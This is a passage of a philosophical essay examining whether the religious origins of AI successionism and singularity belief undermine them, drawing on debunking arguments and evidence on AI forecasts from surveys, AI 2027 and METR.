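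Sutton does not mention moral order in his four premises about inevitability, and he says that both good and bad outcomes are possible. Torres would still count the premises as an eschatology because they predict who will inherit the earth. On Moynihan's distinction they are a forecast, but Sutton goes beyond forecasting when he adds that we should greet the result with pride. The argument from descent fits the idea of an eschatology least well, because children take over from their parents in every generation without history ending.

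### Perfection as the end of the self

Moynihan answers the problem of the unsaved believer by arguing that several traditions connect perfection with the end of the person who reaches it. The Sanskrit word *nirvana* and the Arabic *fana* both refer to spiritual perfection and suggest extinguishing. The Neoplatonists, philosophers of late antiquity, taught that everything came from a perfect unity and would return to it, so nobody could become perfect and remain a separate person. Christian writers applied the idea to history as a whole and pointed to Christ, whom the Bible describes as "perfected" through death.

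This alarmed some Christians, including Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop who warned against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection". Others, such as the Brethren of the Free Spirit, were impatient for it. These medieval radicals believed they could embody God by throwing off moral restraint, since an all-powerful God is not bound by any. Moynihan calls them the spiritual accelerationists of their day. He finds the closest modern precedent in Teilhard de Chardin, who compared the arrival of the posthuman to a tumour that grows out of humanity and takes its place.

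This tradition explains the structure of successionism better than Geraci's apocalypses do, because it allows for a believer who does not expect to be there at the end. It fits e/acc and Moravec's advice to bow out. But Moynihan goes too far when he says that the accelerationists' scheme is "identical" to the older one. The mystics he mentions hoped to be united with God and saw losing themselves as the best thing that could happen to them, but people who die would not be united with Faggella's successor. Moynihan also suspects that some accelerationists welcome human extinction mainly to get attention, in which case the resemblance may lie more in their slogans than in their beliefs.

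A mystic who seeks the end of the self gives up only their own, while a successionist proposes to give up everyone's place in the future, including that of people who have never heard of the idea. None of the traditions Moynihan describes shows how one person could consent to that for another.

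## When the origin of a belief counts against it

Moynihan traces the accelerationists' willingness to disappear back to mystics who hoped to lose themselves in God. A successionist could accept this history and still ask what it has to do with whether AI successors would be good. Philosophers disagree about when, if ever, the origin of a belief is a reason to give it up.

### The genetic fallacy

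*Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan, 2019) begins with the early Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who noticed that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies and clothes. If horses and cattle could paint, he wrote, they would paint their gods as horses and cattle. Most of us feel that this damages Greek theology, but the gods could look like people even if the Greeks believed it only out of vanity. It would be the genetic fallacy to conclude from Xenophanes' remark alone that the gods don't look like people.

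The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934. Four years later, Hans Reichenbach separated how someone came upon a theory from whether there are good grounds for it. A theory in physics, for example, does not become less accurate because of its author's ancestry. Reichenbach had a personal reason to insist on this, because the Nazis condemned theories "of Jewish origin", including his, and he wrote his 1938 book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin.

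We can ask whether the source of a belief gave anyone a reason to hold it without committing the genetic fallacy. If a man expects a letter from the tax office because he dreamed about one, his wife can fairly tell him to ignore the dream, even though the letter may still come.

In his 1927 book on religion, Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, called a belief an illusion when a wish plays a large part in causing it, whether or not the belief is true. A poor girl who believes that a prince will come for her has an illusion, although this has occasionally happened. Aristotle's belief that vermin grow out of dung was an error but not an illusion, since it did not come from a wish. Freud thought religious doctrines were illusions because they satisfy the childhood need for a protective father, which lasts into adult life. He said he was not judging whether they were true, but he found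 it odd that the universe should be arranged just as people would like.

The most famous hostile genealogy is Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). *The Archimedean Urge* (Srinivasan 2015) summarizes it as tracing Christian morality to slaves' resentment of their masters, the relation between creditors and debtors, and priests' desire to dominate. Readers disagree about how this history is supposed to count against Christian morality. Peter Kail thinks it casts doubt on whether our moral beliefs match any moral reality. Raymond Geuss thinks it works on Christians in particular, because they have a flattering and false idea of where their values came from and may lose confidence in them when they learn the truth. Srinivasan thinks Nietzsche cared less about whether morality is true than about its effect, which he thought was to hold back exceptional people.

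### The two premises of a debunking argument

Debunking arguments usually have this form:

1. **Causal premise.** People hold a belief because of a certain process.
2. **Epistemic premise.** That process does not track the truth, so it would have produced the belief just as readily if the belief were false.
3. **Conclusion.** Unless people have other grounds for the belief, they are not justified in holding it.

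The argument concludes that the belief is unjustified, not that it is false, so it avoids the genetic fallacy. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* sets out a common modern version in order to criticize it. In this version, evolution shaped our opinions about what is valuable, and we have no reason to think it would lead us to facts about value that are independent of what we think, so we are not justified in those opinions.

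Showing what caused a belief does not by itself discredit it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory causes his belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, Srinivasan would not believe that Paris is the capital of France if nobody had taught her, but she still knows that it is. A critic who says "you just believe that because you were raised to" also needs to show that the upbringing was a poor source of information on the subject.

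Critics who want to show that a belief is false need a stronger epistemic premise. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, Jong and Visala examine arguments that the process behind religious belief tends towards falsehood. A belief's origin in such a process would be evidence against it. That tendency is harder to establish than mere indifference to the truth, because the critic has to explain why the process goes wrong so consistently.

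### An example with witnesses

An invented example shows how much the epistemic premise matters. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, starts from the fact that most of what we believe comes from other people, so a witness is a reasonable stand-in for a process that produces beliefs.

Suppose a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true before anyone testifies. Of 100 such claims, 20 would be true and 80 false. The table lists four witnesses who differ in how often they would assert the claim. The numbers are illustrative.

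| Asserts the claim if it is true | Asserts the claim if it is false | True assertions in 100 cases | False assertions in 100 cases | Chance that an asserted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 18 | 48 | about 27% |
| 90% | 10% | 18 | 8 | about 69% |
| 10% | 90% | 2 | 72 | about 3% |

The last column is the share of assertions that are true. If the witness asserts each true claim with probability *a* and each false claim with probability *b*, that share is 0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*).

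The first witness would assert the claim 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was true, so the testimony leaves the chance that it is true at 20 per cent. An ordinary debunking argument is meant to show that a belief came from a source like this. The fourth witness usually asserts the claim when it is false, so this testimony is evidence against it. Jong and Visala examine arguments that trace beliefs to this second kind of source.

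Suppose you took someone for the third witness and so put the claim at 69 per cent. You then discover that a company was paying this person, who would have said the same thing 90 per cent of the time whether or not the claim was true. You should go back to 20 per cent. Going down to zero would be the genetic fallacy, because the payment is not evidence that the claim is false.

Evidence from other sources still counts. Suppose you also had a document that was four times as likely to exist if the claim were true as if it were false. The document alone would raise the chance from 20 to 50 per cent. Adding the witness's testimony, if you thought it honest, would raise it to 90 per cent. Once you learned about the payment, you should return to 50 per cent, provided the document did not come from the same person.

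The second witness is like someone who wants a claim to be true but still pays some attention to the facts, so the testimony is worth a little. A critic who discovers a motive therefore has to estimate how strong it is, because many people with a stake in what they say are still worth listening to.

### Better reasons found later

People can acquire a belief for a bad reason and later find a good one. A girl might memorize that seven times eight is fifty-six because she is afraid of her teacher, then lay out seven rows of eight coins and count them. Her fear explains how she came to believe it, but the counting now justifies it.

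*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) applies this point to ethics. If people have sometimes recognized good moral reasons, explaining their moral beliefs by evolution and culture alone leaves something out, just as it would for competent mathematical beliefs. Debunkers doubt that anyone has recognized such reasons, but they cannot simply assume that nobody has.

People are good at finding reasons for what they already want to believe. One way to check for this is to see whether the reasons persuade anyone who did not already hold the belief. Another is to see whether believers become less confident when one of their reasons turns out to be bad. If they always find a replacement and stay just as confident, whatever first led them to the belief is probably still sustaining it.

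### What a debunker has to assume

In the example, we knew how often each witness would assert a falsehood. With a real witness, we could estimate this by checking past statements against the facts. This is harder for moral and religious beliefs, because people disagree about what the facts are.

Srinivasan imagines a critic who tells her that her feminist beliefs are the product of left-wing indoctrination and that a different education would have given her different ones. She would reply that they come from reflecting on women's experiences, including her own, with the help of feminist theory. The critic would say that trusting this theory assumes the beliefs in dispute. Whether her method is a good one depends partly on whether feminism is right, so neither can settle the matter from premises they both accept.

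Also, many debunkers show only that we have no independent reason to think a process leads to true beliefs, when they need to show that it does not. In the example, this is like not knowing how often the witness would assert a false claim. That is a reason to trust the testimony less, but a weaker one than proof of a bribe.

A debunker's own principles also have a history. According to one popular principle, a belief is knowledge only if the believer's method could not easily have led to a false one. Srinivasan remarks that philosophers are much more likely to accept this principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years. If an accident of education is enough to undermine a belief, it undermines this principle too. She adds that an argument can defeat itself and still have a true conclusion, so people who already doubt their beliefs will get little comfort from learning that the debunker's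 argument undermines itself.

Srinivasan thinks that genealogies can, more modestly, make us notice how lucky we must have been if our beliefs are right. William Paley, who died four years before Charles Darwin was born, believed that living things showed the work of a designer. We can say without arrogance that people born after Darwin are luckier, because we can be confident that the evidence would have changed Paley's mind. Srinivasan is not confident that argument alone would persuade a sincere Catholic theologian that homosexuality is permissible. She still thinks she is right and the theologian is wrong, but she cannot show that she is the lucky one without relying on the belief in question.

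### Equality and human rights

If a religious origin were enough to discredit a belief, we would have to give up many beliefs besides belief in the singularity. The American Declaration of Independence says that all men are "created equal" and that their Creator gave them their rights. Many people who dismiss transhumanism as leftover Christianity believe in equality and human rights without believing in a Creator. They need to explain why a religious origin counts against transhumanism but not against equality and human rights.

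Nietzsche, in *Twilight of the Idols*, was willing to give up both. He mocked English moralists who had dropped God but kept Christian morality, writing that Christianity is "a whole view of things thought out together". Like Löwith, who charged that belief in progress lacks grounds without God, he was objecting to missing support and not merely to a religious origin. If God's command were the only reason to treat people as equals, an atheist would have no reason to do so. But a servant's toothache hurts as much as a king's, which is some reason to give their pain equal weight, and the history of Christian morality cannot show that this reason is a bad one.

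Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, finds a similar problem in ethics. Some philosophers use evolution to discredit particular moral beliefs, such as the belief that we have special duties to those close to us, while keeping others. Kahane argues that this selective use is incompatible with a broader argument that threatens all our beliefs about value. If the method works at all, he argues, it radically changes our outlook. He also points out that these arguments presuppose objective values. If what is good depended only on our attitudes, evolution could not have led us away from the truth about value by shaping those attitudes.

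A critic can answer by finding a relevant difference between two beliefs with similar origins. Perhaps there are good secular arguments for equality and none for expecting history to end in a perfect age. If so, the critic's objection rests on the lack of good arguments for the second belief, not on its religious origin.

Historians can also criticize an idea for what people use it to do. Samuel Moyn traces the rise of human rights as a political language to the 1970s. He argues that it has helped to justify Western intervention in former colonies and, by concentrating on whether people have enough, has left room for inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that this blames human rights for the failings of the people who try to put them into practice. Srinivasan replies that Moyn is explaining why the language succeeded, and that it did so partly because powerful people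 found it useful. If Moyn is right, we should watch how governments use the language, but torture may still violate a person's rights. Similarly, showing that a religious idea consoles people or wins them followers may help explain its success, but doesn't settle whether it is true.

### Genealogies that support a belief

An account of a belief's origins can also support the belief. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such accounts vindicatory. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, for example, tried to justify the political arrangements they preferred by describing how people might have come to form a state. In everyday cases, the support can be very direct. Srinivasan believes she is in a lecture hall because she can see it, and eyesight is a good way to find out.

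Some philosophers use a simplified story to learn what an idea is for, a method Matthieu Queloz calls pragmatic genealogy. Edward Craig did this for the idea of knowledge. People who live together cannot each gather all the information they need, so they need to be able to tell whom to ask. Kusch and McKenna write in *The Genealogy of Relativism and Absolutism* that saying someone knows something serves to "flag good informants". Williams used the method to defend truthfulness, and David Hume had earlier explained property in a similar way. The community in the story need not have existed, because the story models needs that real people have.

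This method suits concepts and practices better than claims of fact. If parents tell their children that a spirit in the river drowns swimmers, the belief might save lives, but there would still be no spirit. Likewise, belief in a coming perfect age might have helped people through persecution, but that would not show that the age is coming. The method is also not neutral. Kusch and McKenna conclude that it most naturally favours the view that our standards of knowledge are not objective facts.

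*Vindicating reasons* points to another limit. A vindication of this kind can use only reasons available to people who do not yet hold the belief or value, but some reasons may be available only to people who already do. A man who has never had a friend could see that friends are useful in an emergency, but he might need to have one before he understood the other reasons to value friendship.

Williams thought we should not be disappointed when our outlook has no vindicating history, because history formed us as well as our outlook, and we were never in a position to choose from all the possible outlooks. Srinivasan agrees that we have to start from the outlook we have, but replies that we do not have to keep it.

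### When "it came from religion" is an objection

The claim that a belief came from religion is only the causal premise of an objection. The critic must add that religion is an unreliable source of beliefs on the subject, which many atheists would accept but a theist would not. Srinivasan mentions the extreme case of a belief that must be true because it comes from an all-knowing deity who never lies. Someone who thinks God has revealed how history will end should treat a belief's descent from that revelation as a reason to hold it.

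Theists who dislike transhumanism therefore need a different complaint, either that it has changed what it took from religion or that it was never like religion. The essay in The New Atlantis that questioned the phrase "secular religion" makes the second complaint. It describes transhumanism as "all about pride" and biblical religion as a discipline of humility, and says that transhumanism can no more replace religion than Coke can replace red wine because both are dark and drinkable. The blogger Michael Anissimov used the supposed likeness to recommend transhumanism, writing that Christianity and Islam are transhumanist at base, since they promise escape from death and the concerns of the flesh.

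Atheists have to defend their premise too. One common argument starts from the variety of religions. Srinivasan quotes the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Shaun Nichols on a Christian child who realizes they would have held Hindu beliefs if they had been born into a Hindu family. Christian and Hindu teachings conflict on some points, so a religious upbringing cannot lead everyone to the truth on those points. The child may reasonably become less confident. But an adult Christian can reply that some traditions are more reliable than others, much as Srinivasan does about her feminism. The atheist would then have to argue about Christianity in particular.

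Both sides may be able to agree on the narrower claim that a belief loses support when the method used to reach it proves unreliable. Hal Lindsey's calculation from the founding of Israel pointed to about 1988, and that year passed without the return of Christ. A devout Christian can conclude that people are bad at working out dates from scripture without doubting scripture itself. If a forecaster had taken a date for the singularity from such a calculation, the date would lose whatever support the calculation seemed to provide. A forecaster who reached the same date from the falling price of computing would still have that evidence, and critics would have to examine it.

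## Testing singularity forecasts for wishful thinking

Critics who say that people believe in the singularity because they long to be saved are making a claim about causes. Forecasts offer a way to check it, because a longing strong enough to shape people's expectations should affect the dates they give:

- Forecasters would choose dates within their own lifetimes, so older ones would expect a shorter wait.
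- When a date passed without the event, they would pick a later one and stay just as confident.
- People who hope for the event would expect it sooner than people who fear it.

Even if these effects were found, they would not show that the longing is religious, since atheists also fear death. If they were not found, it would be less likely that longing determines when people expect the singularity, though longing could still affect how they feel about it.

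### The Maes-Garreau law

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, is said to have looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted mind uploading, and to have found that each of them expected it in the year they would turn seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed the Maes-Garreau law, named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict a wonderful technology for about the latest date at which they could still be alive to enjoy it. The evidence for the law is poor. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, notes on its page *The Maes-Garreau Law* that Kelly heard the story from the roboticist Rodney Brooks and that nobody kept the data.

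*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the law on forecasts of human-level AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year given even odds if the forecaster named one. In 55 cases, he and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of those 55 dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death, about 17 per cent would have fallen within those five years.

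The Singularity Institute had a stake in this result, but Armstrong and Sotala published the data and others reanalysed it. If the law held, a forty-year-old who expected to live to eighty would predict a wait of forty years, and a seventy-year-old with the same expectation would predict a wait of ten. Age and waiting time should therefore have a strong negative correlation. In a later version of the dataset, AI Impacts found a correlation of -0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03 per cent of the variation in waiting times.

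This is good evidence that the law doesn't hold for forecasts of human-level AI. But Maes's lost data were about uploading, which might save people from death in a way that human-level AI alone would not. AI Impacts thinks the law could still hold for uploading forecasts. Nobody seems to have repeated her comparison using data that others can check.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) allows a similar test on ordinary people. Its survey went to a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults in 2024, and 1,026 replied. Respondents who expected a development also estimated how soon it would come. Older people have the least time to wait for better medicine, yet they did not expect major medical breakthroughs (a rank correlation of -0.07) or better living standards (-0.04) significantly sooner than younger people did. They did expect mass unemployment (-0.13)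 and superintelligent machines beyond human control (-0.19) sooner. These correlations are small, and "major medical breakthroughs" need not mean a longer life. Still, a wish to be rescued in time would have led older people to expect the good developments sooner, rather than the bad ones.

### Dates that slip

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a second popular suspicion, that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A date twenty years off is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work seem important but won't embarrass them until late in their careers. Choosing a date for that reason would be ordinary self-interest rather than hope of salvation.

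Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the claim that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The database also combines predictions by different people from different decades, so it can show that later forecasters placed the event as many years ahead as earlier ones did, but not that any believer saw a predicted date pass and chose another.

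To test for wishful thinking, we have to follow individual forecasters. In his 1993 talk, Vinge said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a singularity. Vinge died in 2024, before the end of his wider range. He dreaded the event, so wishing for it can hardly explain why he expected it so soon.

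Kurzweil still predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. He was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. The first date fits the Maes-Garreau law, but the second fits only if he lives unusually long, as he intends to, and having two dates to choose from makes it too easy to find a match.

Kurzweil's 2029 prediction has held up better than many people expected. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, though Kurzweil had a longer and harder test in mind. Passing a conversation test does not show that machines can keep redesigning themselves, which the singularity would require.

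The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has moved its dates often, both earlier and later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. The group's members later explained that this was their single most likely year and that their median estimates, the dates by which they gave even odds of its arrival, were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario's numbers and found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July.

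Meanwhile, their forecasts were getting earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this point when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Someone rescuing a failed prophecy doesn't need to publish a mark of 65 per cent. Publishing it lets other people see which evidence moved the date, though it doesn't make the next forecast right.

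### Hope, fear and how soon

The best of the three tests is probably to check whether hopeful people expect AI sooner, as AI Impacts recommended. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) offers a rough version of this test. The institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) and members of the public when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours.

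| Group | Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | Median date for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 2028 |
| Experts | 57.5% | 2030 |
| Public | 42.0% | 2037 |

The more hopeful groups expect faster progress, but there are only three groups, and they differ in what they know as well as in what they hope for. A fair test would compare hopeful and fearful people within each group.

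The Swedish survey comes closer, since it compares individuals. People who expected higher living standards soon also tended to expect mass unemployment (a correlation of 0.59) and uncontrollable superintelligence (0.53) soon. Wishful thinking should make people expect good developments sooner and bad ones later. These respondents seem instead to have applied a general sense of how fast AI was moving to both.

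Many AI researchers also have both hopes and fears about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something as bad as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

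In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the survey also found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. This is some evidence against the theory that a Christian culture makes people expect the singularity soon, although the place of a first degree is only a rough guide to religious upbringing, and ideas can spread beyond the culture they came from, as they did to Masayoshi Son.

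The wording of the question affected forecasts more than any of this. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation until 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. The 50% date for human-level AI was 17 years away when respondents had to name a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they had to name a probability for a given year. Because answers varied this much with the wording, a small effect of hope would be hard to detect.

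AI forecasts show some bias depending on who makes them. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people who predict AI in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that researchers who work on general AI expected it five to sixty years sooner than other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests one explanation, which is that people who already think AI is near are more likely to work on it. That would make expert forecasts earlier, perhaps by decades, even without wishful thinking. But a longing for the singularity could also draw people into the field, and we can't tell from the dates alone which motive brought them there.

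### Experiments on the fear of death

In 2013 Miguel Farias and colleagues looked for the longing more directly, in two experiments on belief in science, which they measured by agreement with statements about its value and its authority as a source of knowledge. They first compared rowers about to race with rowers about to train, 100 in all, and found stronger belief in science among those under the stress of a race. They then asked 60 other people to write about either their own death or dental pain. Those who wrote about death expressed more belief in science. The second experiment is more informative because the topics were assigned at random, but its sample was small.

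In four studies published in 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues asked 952 people about mind uploading. People who were more anxious about death approved of it more, as did people who knew a lot of science fiction. Those who cared strongly about purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn it.

These results support the view that the fear of death makes some people more favorable toward science and uploading. They do not show that it makes anyone expect either to succeed by a certain date, since people can approve of a technology without believing it will work. They also have little bearing on AI successionism, which offers no escape from death.

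### The forecasts of late 2026

If wishful thinking dominated AI forecasts, we would expect them to have been too early. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and mostly found the opposite. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them.

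The exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record, with only one of five settled predictions having come true by September. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both results are consistent with company leaders promoting their products, a motive that doesn't depend on religious belief.

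The serious forecast with the earliest date now comes from people who dread what they are predicting. In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Kokotajlo, previously the boldest of them, had given only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

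Their main reason was a report by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes METR's eleven-week study of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of the company's internal models had risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR then guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the current extra speed, but said this guess was very uncertain. It also ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this.

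Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. Simple extrapolations of several trends then gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The forecast is only as reliable as METR's guess about AI's share, but it is based on measurements, so anyone with better measurements can correct it.

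The people who made this forecast call for a pause in frontier AI development, followed by an international agreement. 凤凰网 reports that Kokotajlo wrote that he felt fear, grief and anger. Longing for the new world is therefore a poor explanation of why they think it is near. They could still be biased, because fear can distort a forecast just as hope can, and so can having a reputation built on a scenario called *AI 2027*.

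The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered in April and May 2026, expected artificial general intelligence much later. The median expert gave it an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. The institute set a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel also answered months before METR's report, so part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 may reflect different questions and older evidence.

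AI companies disagree about whether AI is speeding up its own development, and Google DeepMind has given two different accounts. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In an interview reported by The News International at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may refer to different periods or rest on different standards for a significant gain. Engineers can now try to measure I. J. Good's feedback loop, but even a large speed-up would not show that the acceleration will continue until machines far surpass us.

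### The failed prophets

Sceptics have a shorter argument that doesn't use these measurements. They make a reference-class argument, estimating the chance of an event from how often similar predictions have come true. People have predicted the end of the present world many times and have always been wrong, so those who predict it now are probably wrong too.

The probability we give a singularity forecast depends on which earlier predictions we count as similar. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 prophets have named a date and all have failed, so we give the next one a 1 in 200 chance of being right. Evidence that is a hundred times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false would raise that chance to about 33 per cent. If we instead class the forecast with bold engineering predictions, and one in ten of those comes true, the same evidence would raise the chance to about 92 per cent.

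One reasonable way to choose which past predictions to compare a forecast with is to look at how the forecaster arrived at the date. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated test scores, so the failure of Hal Lindsey's biblical arithmetic is not evidence against their forecast. Physicists also predicted something of unprecedented power when they warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, and the bomb was built within six years.

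This reply does not fully excuse AI forecasters, because their own field's past predictions are also a reference class. Armstrong and Sotala begin with Alan Turing, who in 1950 expected computers to do well in his test by 2000, and their database includes many later dates that have also passed. They conclude that we should be far less certain about any predicted date for AI. Todd's more recent comparison suggests that forecasts can be too late as well as too early.

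People use the argument from failed prophets against fears of AI at least as readily as against hopes for it, but it works less well against fears. If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would have survived to record it. A perfected world would have left many witnesses, so their absence is evidence that no prediction of one has come true. Smaller disasters leave survivors, however, and some predictions of wars and plagues were right.

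James Hughes's 2008 essay on catastrophic threats is more useful to forecasters than the argument from failed prophets, because it identifies biases they can check for in their own reasoning. Hughes warns that millennialism can make people too optimistic, too pessimistic, fatalistic or messianic. Fatalists think the outcome is settled and effort is pointless, while messianic thinkers believe that they or their group have a special part in saving the world. Kurzweil's graphs invite fatalism because no war or depression has changed the trends they show. Sutton's advice to prepare for succession instead of resisting it also invites fatalism. The AI Futures Project is not fatalistic, because it asks people to stop, but it could be too pessimistic. The hope that one small institute would make the first superintelligence friendly was partly messianic.

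### A date is not a recommendation

The evidence from forecasts bears on when human-level AI will come and whether it will improve itself. So far it counts against the idea that a wish for salvation explains most of the predicted dates, though uploading is the main case that nobody has properly tested. The evidence doesn't show whether the result would be good. Lifland and colleagues expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and want an international agreement to hold them back, while Sutton expects succession to take much longer and welcomes it.

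The successionist judgement that it would be good for machines to replace humanity cannot be tested like a dated forecast. On 1 January 2028, anyone will be able to check whether companies have replaced their human researchers. But if machines one day replace humanity, that will not show whether the successionists were right to welcome it.

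## Whether religious descent weakens each successionist argument

Forecasts cannot show whether it would be good for AIs to replace us, so critics of successionism have to challenge its arguments. Tracing an argument to religion weakens it only if a premise it needs came from religion and has no good independent support. The four successionist arguments, from cosmic direction, inevitability, value and descent, differ greatly on both points.

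### Cosmic direction without providence

The argument's vulnerable premise is that we ought to help the universe go where it is tending. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit who saw cosmic history as a rise towards greater intelligence, had a reason to believe this. If a good God guides evolution, helping evolution along means working with God. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, makes the same recommendation without appealing to God, so he needs another reason.

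Physics might give successionism support that doesn't depend on its religious descent. In a passage that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Verdon cites the physicist Jeremy England's work to support his claim that matter tends to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and he wants his movement to speed this up. But a forest fire also turns free energy into entropy, and nobody has a duty to start one, so the physics alone doesn't show that anyone should speed the process up.

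Evolution's record is also a weak reason to trust whatever comes next, because it includes parasites and cancer as well as eyesight and affection. We value eyesight because seeing is good for us, and the trend that led to it gives us no further reason to value it. The philosopher Bernard Williams remarks in *The Human Prejudice* that if any evolutionary development is spectacular, it is the spread and variety of insects. An argument that treats evolution's products as evidence of what should come next could therefore support insects as well as it supports AI.

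Peters (2024), in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, finds the same step from what is to what ought to be in the transhumanist Simon Young. Young wrote that we should act "in harmony with the essential nature of the evolutionary process". He also wanted people to replace Darwinian evolution with evolution by design and so escape "slavery to the selfish genes". If we may reject evolution's methods when we dislike them, its direction doesn't oblige us to follow it either.

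An atheist could still consistently hold that the universe tends towards the good although nobody arranged it, but neither Verdon nor Sutton has given any evidence for this. Without providence, the premise has no support, and a reader can see that without knowing its history.

The genealogy explains why people overlook the gap. In a culture that believed in providence for centuries, people can easily take a direction in history as a recommendation. The genealogy is a stronger objection to someone who offers no argument and says the duty is just obvious. Their only evidence is the feeling of obviousness, which is poor evidence if people would have that feeling whether or not the duty existed. But the history is uncertain, because Moynihan shows that today's accelerationists resemble Teilhard without showing that they got the idea from him.

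### What would make succession less certain

Richard Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable rests on premises about governments, researchers and power. The evidence for these premises includes competition between countries and the progress of AI so far. The premises have no religious content, so tracing successionism back to religion gives no reason to doubt them.

Religious descent could give a reason to doubt that succession is inevitable. Evidence about competition can show that succession is likely, but calling it inevitable means that nothing could stop it. We can learn where someone's certainty comes from by asking what would reduce it. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the largest AI systems, and inspectors confirmed for twenty years that both had complied. Someone who relied on the evidence would become less sure that succession was coming, while someone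 attached to the story would call the twenty years a delay. Sutton makes it too easy to call it a delay, because he expects the most intelligent beings to gain power over time but sets no deadline.

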